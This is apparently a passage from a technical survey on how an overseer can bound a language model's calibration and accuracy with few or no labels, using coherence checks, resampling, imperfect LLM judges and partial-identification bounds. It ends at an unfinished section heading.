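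When the questions are unrelated, the lower limit is zero whatever confidences the model states, because each correct answer could have been decided by a coin weighted to match the stated confidence. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, uses this argument to prove that unlabeled answers to a single kind of question can never show that a model is miscalibrated, unless the correct answer is the same every time.

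Suppose the overseer learns that 70 of the 100 answers are right, but not which ones. The model's average confidence is 0.78, so the calibration error is at least 0.08. It equals 0.08 if, for example, 54 of the more confident answers and 16 of the others are right. The error is largest if all 40 of the less confident answers are right and only 30 of the other 60 are, which gives 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.40. Knowing the overall accuracy therefore narrows the range from 0–0.78 to 0.08–0.40. If overall accuracy had been 78%, the range would have been 0–0.32, and the model might still have been perfectly calibrated.

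Labels from one annotator with unknown error rates can't determine the calibration error either. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives an example in which the same confidences and annotations are consistent with calibration errors of both 1/8 and 5/32.

### What incoherent probabilities prove

An overseer can do better with complement pairs, which are pairs of statements where exactly one is true. From here on, the model gives the probability that each statement is true, so a "no" with 70% confidence becomes 0.3.

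Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a statement and 0.5 to its negation. Anyone who thought these probabilities fair would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and always pay exactly $1, so whoever sells both is guaranteed a profit of 20 cents. Bettors call a set of bets with a guaranteed profit a Dutch book. As Andrews and Sarkar (2026) explain in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent, meaning that no probability distribution fits them all.

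Incoherent probabilities are also needlessly inaccurate. If a model assigns 0.7 to a statement and 0.5 to its negation, subtracting 0.1 from each lowers the summed squared error from 0.34 to 0.32 if the statement is true, and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it is false. The overseer can therefore improve the forecasts without knowing the answer. In general, if the two probabilities add up to 1 + e, subtracting e/2 from each lowers the summed squared error by e²/2.

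We need many pairs to draw a conclusion about calibration. Exactly half the statements in them are true, so if the model's average probability is 0.6, its stated probabilities exceed the share of true statements by 0.1 on average. The calibration error must be at least 0.1, because gaps in opposite directions can't cancel in it.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) collected data we can use for this test. They asked about 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three, and compared Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, with the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. For Qwen, they tried both the probabilities it writes out and those it gives internally to "yes" and "no" as its first word. The first two columns show how far the probabilities of a statement and its negation were from adding up to 1. The last column is half the absolute value of the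 second.

| | Average miss, ignoring direction | Average miss, counting direction | Calibration error is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | +0.054 | 0.027 |
| Qwen, written probabilities | 0.122 | +0.054 | 0.027 |
| Qwen, first-word probabilities | 0.293 | −0.264 | 0.132 |

A different check gives a higher minimum calibration error for Jev. It gave statements of the form "the label is X" an average probability of 0.380, but only a third of them are true, so its calibration error on those statements is at least 0.047.

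Qwen's written probabilities are about twice as incoherent as Jev's, but they don't prove any more miscalibration, because more of the misses cancel out. Kato gives an example that shows why using the first column instead would be a mistake. A model gives every true statement a probability of 1, every false statement 0, and every negation 0.5. If half the statements are true, the model is perfectly calibrated on both the statements and the negations, although every pair misses by 0.5.

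The overseer can sometimes prove more by looking at each stated value separately. To the pairs (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5), Kato adds (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25), with all four equally common. The average probabilities for the statements and their negations still add up to 1, so the test based on averages finds nothing. But if the statements given 0 are false and those given 1 are true, then the negations given 0.75 are all true and those given 0.25 are all false, so the calibration error is 1/16. Kato proves that no answer key gives a lower figure. Half the average miss is 3/16, so reporting that as the calibration error would overstate what the answers prove by a factor of three.

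Kato also developed a version of this test for random samples and ran it on four models and two text classification datasets. Kato dropped one of the eight combinations after an unpromising pilot. The other seven gave positive lower limits, from 0.029 to 0.194. These were about half to nine tenths of the calibration errors Kato estimated using labels, which is a good result for a method that uses none. A simpler test that looks only at averages did about as well on most of the seven, so an overseer may not lose much by using it.

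The overseer still can't tell which probabilities are wrong. If a model gives the first statement in every pair 0.7 and the second 0.5, perhaps 70% of the first statements are true and only the 0.5s are wrong, or half of them are true and only the 0.7s are wrong.

Making the probabilities coherent doesn't necessarily improve calibration either. For the model that gave every negation 0.5, the nearest coherent pairs are (0.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.25). Switching to them halves the summed squared error, from 0.25 to 0.125. But the calibration error rises from 0 to 0.25, because statements given a probability of 0.25 are now never true and those given 0.75 always are.

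A model's probabilities can be coherent without being calibrated. A model that gives 0.9 to one statement in every pair and 0.1 to the other passes every test in this section so far, but its calibration error could be anything from 0 to 0.9.

### Consistency checks for forecasters

These tests are particularly useful for forecasts, since nobody has labels for events that haven't happened yet. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied ten checks to forecasters built from eight language models. One check is that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1. Another is that the probability of A and B both happening equals the probability of A times the probability of B if A happens.

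They scored each set of forecasts by the profit a bettor could guarantee from it. A set failed if that profit was at least as large as it would be for a forecaster who gave an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on 58% of questions from prediction markets and 52% of questions based on news articles.

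After the events resolved, Paleka and colleagues compared these scores with each forecaster's Brier score, its average squared error. The conditional probability check was a good guide to accuracy, with correlations of 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. The negation check, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36, was not a good guide. On the news questions, forecasters that did better on it tended to be slightly less accurate.

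Andrews and Sarkar found a similar relationship when they asked 15 models about the next day's stock returns. Ranking the models by coherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91. However, large differences in coherence went with small differences in accuracy. The guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold between models, while the Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216. They also point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

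Correlations like these help an overseer guess which of several forecasters is best, but they put no limit on any one forecaster's error. They could also disappear if developers optimized for the checks. Paleka and colleagues tried a mild form of this by asking GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusting its forecasts to fit together. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on others, and accuracy did not reliably improve. (A forecaster that always says 50% passes the negation check perfectly.)

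This is consistent with the guaranteed improvement of 0.02 in the earlier example, because that guarantee covers both forecasts together. If the statement given a probability of 0.7 is true, lowering that probability to 0.6 makes the forecast worse, and the gain comes entirely from the forecast for the negation. The adjusted forecaster reported only its forecast for the original question, so the guarantee did not apply.

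### Variation across repeated answers

The overseer can also estimate confidence by asking a model the same question many times. Self-consistency is the share of the sampled answers that match the model's main answer. Semantic entropy groups answers with the same meaning and calculates

−Σ p log p,

where p is the share of answers in each group. If a model answers "Paris" seven times, "Lyon" twice and "Marseille" once, its self-consistency is 0.7 and its semantic entropy is 0.80, using natural logarithms. If it answers "Paris" all ten times, they are 1 and 0.

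Both numbers measure how spread out the model's answers are, and neither depends on which answer is correct. An overseer who treats self-consistency as the probability of being right assumes that the model is calibrated in this sense.

This assumption is reasonable for some models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models, which are trained only to predict text, are well calibrated when researchers measure confidence by sampling answers. But instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke this calibration, and so did step-by-step reasoning. Most models that people use have had some further training, and many reason before answering.

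*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports a similar decline. The usual measure is how often a method ranks a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one, and guessing would score 50%. Semantic entropy scored 78% on base models and 51% on instruction-tuned ones. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to questions the tuned models had got wrong with high confidence, the models repeated the same made-up name in 68.4% of cases.

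In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples from errors that varied. Semantic entropy scored 82–92% on the varying errors but only 36–54% on the repeated ones. The low scores on repeated errors follow almost from the definition, since no right answer can vary less than an error that never varies. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer varying errors on science questions than smaller models did, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. If this continues, resampling will be unable to detect a growing share of models' errors.

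These errors are more common in some models and subjects than in others. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) sampled eight answers per question on a set of financial questions. Qwen3-8B was unanimous on 82% of questions, and about 23% of its unanimous answers were wrong, which is 19% of all its answers. Llama-3.1-8B was unanimous much less often, and about 14% of its unanimous answers were wrong. On a second set of financial questions, only 4–7% of all the models' answers were unanimous and wrong. These are small models, but the finance study in the opening section also found many consistent errors in frontier models.

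Semantic entropy also does badly on questions where many people share a misconception. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a score of 58% on TruthfulQA and attributes this to models picking up misconceptions from people and repeating them confidently.

Changing the question can expose some repeated errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. On 28% of the questions, everyone who ran the test got a unanimous wrong answer. But when the researchers shuffled the options, the model's most common answer kept the same content in only 56% of cases, so it had sometimes been choosing a position in the list. An overseer could find this out without labels. (Some of the questions may also have been ambiguous or had the wrong answer in the key.)

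Asking a different model can help too. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. But errors were highly correlated in Kohli's panel, so this low overlap doesn't hold for every task.

### Correcting confidence with a reference model or a few labels

If instruction-tuning damages calibration, the base model may be a useful reference. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a weaker reference model is calibrated and uses it to correct a stronger one. In the paper's example, both models estimate the chance that an investment will double. The stronger model gives 10% for half of the investments and 70% for the rest, while the reference gives 50% for all of them. If the reference is calibrated, half the investments double. The stronger model's average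 estimate is 40%, so its calibration error must be at least 0.1.

Their method changes the stronger model's probabilities as little as possible to make them compatible with the reference. In this example, it raises 10% to 20% and 70% to 80%, which lowers the average squared error by 0.01 no matter how the successes are split between the two groups. Kong and colleagues reduced calibration error by more than 40% on common benchmarks by using base models as references for their instruction-tuned versions. The guarantee depends on the reference, though. They prove a weaker version for a reference that is only slightly miscalibrated, but an overseer would need labels to measure its miscalibration.

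EliCal, short for "Elicitation-Then-Calibration", uses a small number of labels directly. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 under the title *Annotation-Efficient Honesty Alignment via Confidence Elicitation and Calibration*. Despite the titles, they measure something closer to calibration than to honesty as we have defined it.

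In the method's first stage, a model answers 567,647 questions 20 times each and learns to predict, before answering a question, how consistent its answers will be. This stage doesn't require known answers. In the second stage, the researchers train the model further, on 1,000 questions with known answers, to predict the share of its sampled answers that are correct. They train a small set of added parameters and leave the original model unchanged so that its answers don't get worse.

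The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. "Ranking" is how often the method gives a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The familiar datasets are the five that supplied the training questions, and the new ones are five others.

| Method | Ranking, familiar datasets | Calibration error, familiar datasets | Ranking, new datasets | Calibration error, new datasets |
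|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency from 20 samples | 74% | 0.16 | 70% | 0.27 |
| First stage only, no labels | 71% | 0.13 | 70% | 0.24 |
| 1,000 labels, no first stage | 73% | 0.15 | 77% | 0.12 |
| EliCal with 1,000 labels | 84% | 0.05 | 84% | 0.06 |

EliCal's ranking score was 86% on both groups of datasets with labels for all 567,647 questions, only slightly higher than with 1,000 labels. The gain was smaller for Llama3-8B-Instruct, where EliCal scored 80% on the familiar datasets and plain self-consistency scored 77%.

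Ni and colleagues are right to report both calibration error and a ranking score, because a method can do well on one and poorly on the other. On the familiar datasets, Thermometer had an average calibration error of only 0.06 but a ranking score of 59%. This method mostly lowered the model's confidence on every question until the average was close to the model's accuracy, and that does little to show which answers to trust.

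The labels mattered most on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Self-consistency scored 55% there, barely better than guessing, and EliCal scored 82%. An overseer without labels could not have known that self-consistency worked well on some of these datasets and hardly at all on this one.

The figure of 1,000 labels leaves out those Ni and colleagues used to choose which version of each trained model to keep. They made that choice using the test questions from the familiar datasets, which probably makes the results on those datasets look better than they should. The new datasets are a fairer test, but most of the questions in both groups come from Wikipedia. EliCal learns from the labeled questions how self-consistency relates to accuracy. An overseer who applies it to other questions assumes that the relationship stays the same, and can test that assumption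 only by getting labels for some of those questions.

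## Bounds from judges with known error rates

An overseer with no labels for a model's statements may still know something about the accuracy of the judge that checks them. For example, tests on other statements may have shown that the judge's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b. Chen and colleagues use these bounds to work out how many of the model's statements could be true.

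Let θ be the share of statements that are true and w the share that the judge accepts. The judge accepts at least aθ of all the statements, because it accepts at least a share a of the true ones, so w ≥ aθ. It can't accept more than all of the true statements and a share 1 − b of the false ones, so w ≤ θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b). Rearranging these inequalities gives

(w + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ w/a,

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1.

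Suppose a judge accepts 60% of the statements, a = 0.9 and b = 0.8. Then between 50% and 66.7% of the statements are true. At the lower bound, the judge accepts every true statement and 20% of the false ones. At the upper bound, it accepts 90% of the true statements and none of the false ones. Both cases give the 60% acceptance rate that the overseer saw, so the bounds are sharp.

If the judge's sensitivity is exactly 90% and its specificity exactly 80%, the share of true statements is

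θ = (w + b − 1)/(a + b − 1) = 0.4/0.7,

or 57.1%. Epidemiologists have used this correction since Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978. The 17-point range in the first calculation therefore comes entirely from the words "at least".

With several judges, the overseer can calculate a range for the share of true statements from each judge and keep the overlap. This works however strongly the judges' errors are correlated, because each range depends on only one judge. If the ranges don't overlap, at least one of the assumed error rates is wrong. Suppose two judges each have a sensitivity and specificity of at least 90%, and one accepts 80% of the statements while the other accepts 60%. The first judge's verdicts imply that at least 77.8% of the statements are true, and the second's imply that at most 66.7% are. A single yes/no judge's verdicts can never show that its assumed minimums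 are wrong, because a perfect judge would satisfy those minimums and could have given the same verdicts.

Wide bounds of this kind can still be useful. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) used limits on test accuracy to bound the prevalence of COVID-19 early in the pandemic, and found that these bounds ruled out some of the bolder speculation of the time.

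### Scores with more than two values

An overseer could ask a judge about each statement five times and use the share of yes answers as a score. The same bounds apply if true statements have an average score of at least a and false ones an average of at most 1 − b. These bounds depend only on the mean of all the scores, and Chen and colleagues show that the full distribution can be more informative.

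In the simulation, 65% of the statements are true and the mean score is 0.568. With a = b = 0.7, the mean alone limits the share of true statements to between 0.383 and 0.812.

| Number of yeses | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of statements | 11.8% | 13.7% | 15.2% | 17.8% | 20.8% | 20.7% |

For the share of true statements to be 0.383, every true statement would need five yeses, but only 20.7% of the statements got that many, so the other 17.6% would have to come from statements with four or fewer. Even if they all had four, the remaining statements, which would be the false ones, would have an average score of 0.36, above the assumed maximum of 0.3. That average falls to 0.3 only when the share of true statements reaches 0.479, which is the new lower limit.

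The upper limit falls for a similar reason. If 81.2% of the statements were true, all the others would need zero yeses, and too few statements have zero. The range becomes 0.479 to 0.784, 29% narrower, without any new assumption about the judge. The range narrowed less with a = b = 0.6, where only the lower limit moved, from 0.280 to 0.317. With a single yes/no verdict, the range doesn't narrow, because the mean already determines the whole distribution.

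### Three judges of toxicity

Chen and colleagues also tried the bounds on the 1,000 responses mentioned earlier, 65% of which experts judged toxic. Here, flagging a toxic response corresponds to accepting a true statement.

| Judge | Share flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Implied share of toxic responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 79.5% | 87.1% | 49.7% to 70.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3% | 66.2% | 84.9% | 39.1% to 73.0% |
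| Claude 2 | 27.2% | 34.5% | 86.3% | 15.6% to 78.9% |

GPT-4's range lies inside the other two judges' ranges, so they don't narrow it. Chen and colleagues found that using the frequencies of all eight verdict patterns doesn't narrow it either.

The range is narrower if the overseer records which model gave which verdict. An overseer who stores only the number of votes for each response has to use the judges' average flagging rate and average error rates, which makes the range nearly twice as wide, from 34.8% to 73.1%. For another 28,194 responses, only the vote counts were available. These imply that at least 55.4% of the responses were toxic but give no upper limit below 100%.

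Another option is to use only the unanimous verdicts. All three models flagged 18.5% of the responses, and about 92% of those were toxic, so at least 17% of all the responses were toxic. None of the models flagged 34.8%, and about 74% of those were not toxic, so at most 74% of all the responses were toxic. This range is much wider than the one from GPT-4 alone. The 92% would also be hard to reuse, because in a batch with fewer toxic responses, a larger share of the unanimous flags would be false alarms.

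The error rates in the table are estimates from 650 toxic and 350 other responses, so Chen and colleagues repeated the calculation with lower confidence limits, chosen so that all six hold at once with at least 95% probability. GPT-4's sensitivity fell to 75.5% and its specificity to 82.3%, which widened the range from 21 points to 28 (46.8%–74.4%). The corresponding range is 48 points wide with only vote counts, so allowing for uncertainty in the error rates widens the range less than ignoring which judge cast each vote.

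Knowing how sensitivity and specificity are related can recover some of the lost precision. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows this for medical tests whose accuracy researchers can only bound because the reference test also makes mistakes. Suppose half the statements in a calibration set are true and the judge accepts 55% of them all. Its sensitivity must then be exactly 10 points higher than its specificity, so if the sensitivity is between 85% and 95%, the specificity is between 75% and 85%. When this judge accepts 60% of some new statements, between 56.3% and 58.3% of them are true. Ignoring the relationship would widen this range to between 50% and 64.3%.

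These calculations all assume that the error rates still hold for the new statements. The toxicity study can't test this, because its error rates come from the same 1,000 responses. The larger batch gives some reason to doubt it. The three models flagged 61.6% of that batch on average, but at their measured sensitivities they would have flagged only 60.1% even if every response had been toxic. Either nearly all of those responses were toxic, or the models' error rates were different on that batch.

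### Error rates measured somewhere else

Developers often use a judge to grade AI agents, which work through a task in many steps. The judge reads a record of the steps and decides whether the agent succeeded. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, a paper for a conference in February 2027, calculate what happens when an overseer measures a judge's error rates once and uses them for every agent. If the measured rates are a and b but the judge's actual rates on a new agent's work are a* and b*, the corrected success rate is off by

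[θ(a* − a) + (1 − θ)(b − b*)] / (a + b − 1).

Suppose a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, but the judge recognizes only 70% of the new agent's successes. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time, the judge accepts 50% of its attempts. The correction turns this into 42.9%, which is 17.1 points too low. The raw figure is only 10 points too low, and more attempts would not reduce the corrected figure's error.

A drop like this is plausible. Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of three judges grading web-browsing agents. The judges recognized 84–88% of successes in the shortest third of the records but only 18–48% in the longest third. An agent that takes more steps would therefore look worse than it is, even if the agent's identity is hidden from the judge. Length may not be the cause of the drop, since longer records probably also come from harder tasks.

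Taking the majority of a judge's repeated verdicts can increase errors. Suppose the judge recognizes a success 80% of the time in short records and 40% of the time in long ones, and its repeated verdicts are independent. With many verdicts per record, the majority will recognize nearly all the successes in short records but miss nearly all those in long ones.

In a partly simulated test with four agents, Ameur and colleagues gave the correction the exact average error rates for the calibration data. The corrected success rates were still off by 17 points on average, and the correction never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts. Random checks of the agents' own work nearly eliminated the bias, but they require labels for that work.

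Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem with real judges. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 71.8%. Fiedler had Mistral Large judge their reasoning, and corrected both models' results with error rates measured only on Qwen's answers. The corrected results estimated that Gemma 3 12B was 33 points behind Qwen, with a 95% confidence interval from 19 to 49 points. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the estimated gap was 22 points in the same direction.

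Mistral Large had accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. When the overseer uses the same error rates for both models, the corrected difference between them is

(w₁ − w₂)/(a + b − 1),

where w₁ and w₂ are the shares of their answers that the judge accepts. For any judge that is better than chance, the denominator is positive and at most 1. A shared correction can therefore magnify the difference in the raw verdicts but never reverse it. The raw verdicts already had Gemma 3 almost 13 points behind, and dividing by 0.38 turned this into 33.

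Fiedler suggests checking whether a + b − 1 differs between the models before using the same error rates for them. The check found a clear difference in biology, but it is not enough. In mathematics, it found no clear difference, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 6 to 9 points when the models were almost equally accurate. Measuring the error rates separately for each model avoided this falsely confident result, but in biology the interval for the difference with Mistral Large ran from −64 to +53 points.

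The overseer can make the same mistake with bounds. Mistral Large accepted 69.9% of Gemma 3's biology answers. If we treat Mistral Large's error rates on Qwen's answers as minimums, we get a range of 24% to 71% for Gemma 3's accuracy, which excludes the true figure. Minimums that hold for both models give ranges of 14% to 94% for Gemma 3 and 50% to 100% for Qwen. Both ranges are correct, but they overlap, so they can't show which model is more accurate.

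A correction can fail in this way even when nobody is trying to fool the judge. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) makes this point about a related practice, adjusting a judge's stated confidence on one subject and reusing the adjustment on another.

When the overseer knows the judge's error rates for some kinds of work but not others, Ameur and colleagues recommend correcting the verdicts only where the rates are known. In one example, the rates are known only for attempts with short records, which are 80% of an agent's attempts. Successes among these make up 44.5% of all attempts. The other 20% could all be failures or all be successes, so the overall success rate is between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate is 52.5%. Applying the error rates for short records to all attempts gives 43.1%, which is outside the range.

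This approach needs a lot of calibration data if the judge's errors depend on several factors. Ameur and colleagues divided attempts into 48 categories by length, type of task and use of tools, and required at least five labeled successes and five labeled failures in each. With 600 labels, the categories that qualified covered 21% of an agent's attempts on average, which would leave a range 79 percentage points wide. With 4,800 labels, they covered about 80%.

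### Assuming that a judge is only so bad

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) also limits the judge's error rates, but produces a single estimate instead of a range. The paper estimates how often a model's answers fail, for instance by being unsafe. People label a small sample of the answers, and a judge gives verdicts on those and many more. The method then finds the failure rate and judge error rates that make all the data most probable, while keeping each error rate inside an interval.

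The intervals come from the same human labels, so the method still needs labels. The intervals mainly stop the estimates from straying when labels are scarce. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, they reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other ways of combining the same data. Using separate error rates for different levels of the judge's confidence increased the reduction to about 30%.

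Shen and colleagues use 75% intervals by default, which are narrow enough that a true error rate will often fall outside them. These intervals can suit an overseer who wants the best guess from a few labels, but not one who wants a guarantee. They also prove that fixing the judge's error rates at slightly wrong values leaves some bias, however much data is collected. The false alarm rate matters most when failures are rare. If 5% of answers fail, a small mistake about the false alarm rate causes 19 times as much bias as an equal mistake about the share of failures the judge catches.

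### Can a model of the judge remove its bias?

Instead of measuring a judge's errors, some researchers try to estimate them from the verdicts. Judges often prefer longer answers, for example, so it seems natural to include a bonus for length in a statistical model and then subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that this can't work if the judge's comparisons are the only data. In the usual model, the log odds that a judge prefers answer A to answer B are

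q_A − q_B + c(x_A − x_B) + k,

where q is an answer's quality, x is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, c is the bonus for length, and k is the judge's preference for whichever answer it sees first.

Suppose A is long, B is short, and the judge prefers A with log odds of 2 after allowing for order. A might be better by 2 with no bonus for length, the answers might be equally good with a bonus of 2, or B might be better by 1 with a bonus of 3. With more answers, we can add any number to the quality of every long answer and subtract it from the length bonus c without changing the probability of any verdict. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of comparisons by real judges, where every value of c fitted equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

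Statistical software will still return a value for c if the analyst supplies a prior, a distribution of values considered plausible beforehand. The usual prior amounts to assuming that length and quality are unrelated. Xu and colleagues built a test where this was true and asked 15 judges to find the five best of 30 answers. For five cheaper judges, the correction raised the share of the best answers they found by 20 to 32 percentage points. It made little or no difference for most of the stronger judges. But on a set of summaries that people rated higher when they were longer, the same correction lowered the share from 52% to 43%. The overseer can't tell from the comparisons which situation applies, but often can with a few dozen trusted labels.

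The overseer can, however, measure a preference for whichever answer comes first by showing the same pair in both orders. Xu and colleagues make the bonus for length measurable in a similar way, by writing each answer in a short version and a version padded with phrases that add no content. If the padding doesn't change an answer's quality, any preference between the two versions is bias. This assumption replaces one about all the answers and is much easier to check.

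This method doesn't work for every bias that matters for truthfulness. An overseer can change a claim's length without changing its meaning, but can't change how many people believe it. If a judge favors popular misconceptions, rewording can't separate that preference from its ability to recognize the truth.

### Relative and absolute bias

Comparing scores from several judges can show how their biases differ. Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, had six models score the same 55 software tasks in eight languages. On average, GPT-4o's scores were 36 points higher than GPT-5.4's in English and 11 points lower in Spanish. They estimate such differences without labels by taking a judge's average score in a language, subtracting the judge's average over all languages and the language's average over all judges, and adding the overall average.

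For example, suppose judge A gives average scores of 80 in English and 60 in Swahili, while judge B gives 70 in both. The average across judges is 75 in English, 65 in Swahili, and 70 overall. Judge A's bias is 80 − 70 − 75 + 70 = 5 in English and −5 in Swahili. Judge B's bias is −5 in English and 5 in Swahili. After the correction, both judges' averages are 75 in English and 65 in Swahili.

Suppose both judges had scored Swahili another 5 points lower. The formula would give the same four biases, because the extra 5 points disappear when we subtract the average for Swahili. We can therefore tell from the data how each judge's treatment of a language differs from the panel's, but not whether the whole panel is too harsh. The remaining 10-point gap in the example could mean that the work in Swahili is worse, that both judges underrate it, or both.

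We can treat even the relative figures as biases only if we assume the judges should differ by the same amount in every language. A judge that reads Spanish unusually well might have good reason to differ from the others in Spanish, and the correction would remove that justified difference along with any bias.

Mahmood and colleagues report that the correction made the ordering of the judges by score much more consistent between languages, but the correction nearly guarantees this by construction. Their better evidence is a second panel of five judges, whose agreement with human preferences rose from 68.7% to 76.6%. It is hard to see how the correction alone could have caused this rise, because the estimated biases in each language add up to zero across the judges. Subtracting them leaves the panel's average score unchanged, and Mahmood and colleagues compared that average with the human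 preferences. To find out whether a whole panel is too harsh in Swahili, the overseer would need ratings from outside the panel.

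## Labels for some of the questions

Suppose a model has given 1,000 answers, and people check 200 of them and find that 180 are right. If the overseer drew those 200 at random, the model's accuracy on all 1,000 is about 0.90, give or take 0.04. If they are simply the answers that people were able to check, its accuracy could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.98. (Honesty would also require labels for what the model believes.)

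### Random audits

The margin of 0.04 is the usual 95% margin for a random sample, 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200). It depends on the number of labels and hardly at all on the number of answers, so 200 random labels would give about the same margin for a million answers. The overseer needs no assumptions about which questions are hard or how the model's errors are related. Drawing the sample after the model has answered prevents it from answering the audited questions differently.

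Random audits are less useful for rare failures. If all 200 audited answers are right, the overseer can be 95% confident only that accuracy is above 98.5%. Showing with the same confidence that it is above 99.9% would take about 3,000 labeled answers, all of them right.

Real audits are also often incomplete. Suppose the overseer draws 200 answers at random, but experts can't settle 20 of them, and 170 of the other 180 are right. Leaving out the unsettled answers gives an accuracy of 94%. But all 20 could be wrong or all 20 could be right, so the sample's accuracy is between 85% and 95%. Sampling error makes the range for the whole pool a little wider.

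### Answers that nobody can check

The range from 0.18 to 0.98 comes from the same reasoning. Let u be the unknown share of right answers among the 800 that nobody checked. Overall accuracy is the average for the two groups, weighted by their size:

accuracy = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × u = 0.18 + 0.8u.

Since u can be anything from 0 to 1, accuracy can be anything from 0.18 to 0.98. The width of this range, 0.8, equals the share of answers that were not checked, regardless of accuracy on the checked answers.

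Manski (1988) derived this bound in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* and applied it to the survey of homeless people mentioned earlier. Interviewers in Minneapolis spoke to 106 homeless men in December 1985. Six months later they found 64 of them again, and 21 of those 64 had a home. If none of the other 42 men had a home, 20% of all the men did, and if all 42 had one, 59% did. The interviewers found only 14 of the 31 women again, and the range for women was 10% to 65%. The men's rate could have been anywhere from 45 points lower than the women's to 50 points higher.

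An overseer can compare two models more precisely if both answer the same questions, because their accuracies can differ only where their answers do. Suppose the first model gets 180 of the 200 checked questions right and a second gets 150, and their answers differ on just 40 of the 800 unchecked questions. The first model's accuracy is then between 1 percentage point lower and 7 points higher than the second's, although either accuracy alone could lie anywhere in an 80-point range.

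The same bound works for ratings. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows that if ratings run from 1 to M, the width of the range of possible averages is M − 1 times the share of missing ratings. If 80% of the ratings on a scale of 1 to 5 are missing, the range is 3.2 points wide.

### Adding assumptions one at a time

| Assumption about the 800 unchecked answers | Overall accuracy |
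|---|---|
| None | 0.18 to 0.98 |
| The model did no better on them than on the checked ones | 0.18 to 0.90 |
| At least half of them are right | 0.58 to 0.98 |
| Both of the above | 0.58 to 0.90 |
| The model did equally well on them | 0.90 |

The last row gives the same number as a random audit. In a random audit, the overseer's random sampling justifies the assumption that the two groups are alike, but nothing justifies that assumption here. Manski calls it "wishful extrapolation" to extend a result beyond the data using untenable assumptions.

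*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) uses an assumption like the one in the second row. By April 6, 2020, fewer than 2% of people in Illinois, New York and Italy had been tested, so the test results alone gave almost no information about how many people had caught the virus. But authorities mostly tested people who had symptoms or had been near someone infected. Manski and Molinari therefore assumed that the infection rate was no higher among untested people than among tested ones. They also assumed that positive results were always right and that 10–40% of negative results were wrong. These assumptions lowered the upper limit on the infection rate from nearly 100% to 52% in Illinois, 65% in New York and 51% in Italy. The lower limits stayed below 1%.

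Their assumption was credible because they knew how people came to be tested. The corresponding assumption about a model is plausible if the questions people can check are mainly the easier ones. But some answers, such as the result of a long calculation that nobody has time to repeat, are hard to check for reasons that have little to do with how hard the question is for the model.

The assumption that at least half of the unchecked answers are right needs its own justification. A model that guesses on yes/no questions will get about half of them right, but one that has picked up common misconceptions can do worse. On questions with many possible answers, a model that guesses will get very few right.

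The overseer may also know why some labels are missing. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) studied HIV in Malawi, where some test results were missing because of careless data collection. If the carelessness was unrelated to who was infected, those results could be treated as missing at random, which narrows the range. Suppose in our example that people could have checked 700 of the 1,000 answers but had time for only a random 200 of those 700. Accuracy on the 700 is then about 0.90, and overall accuracy is between 0.63 and 0.93, a range of 30 points instead of 80, plus a small sampling error.

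### When the share of true answers is known

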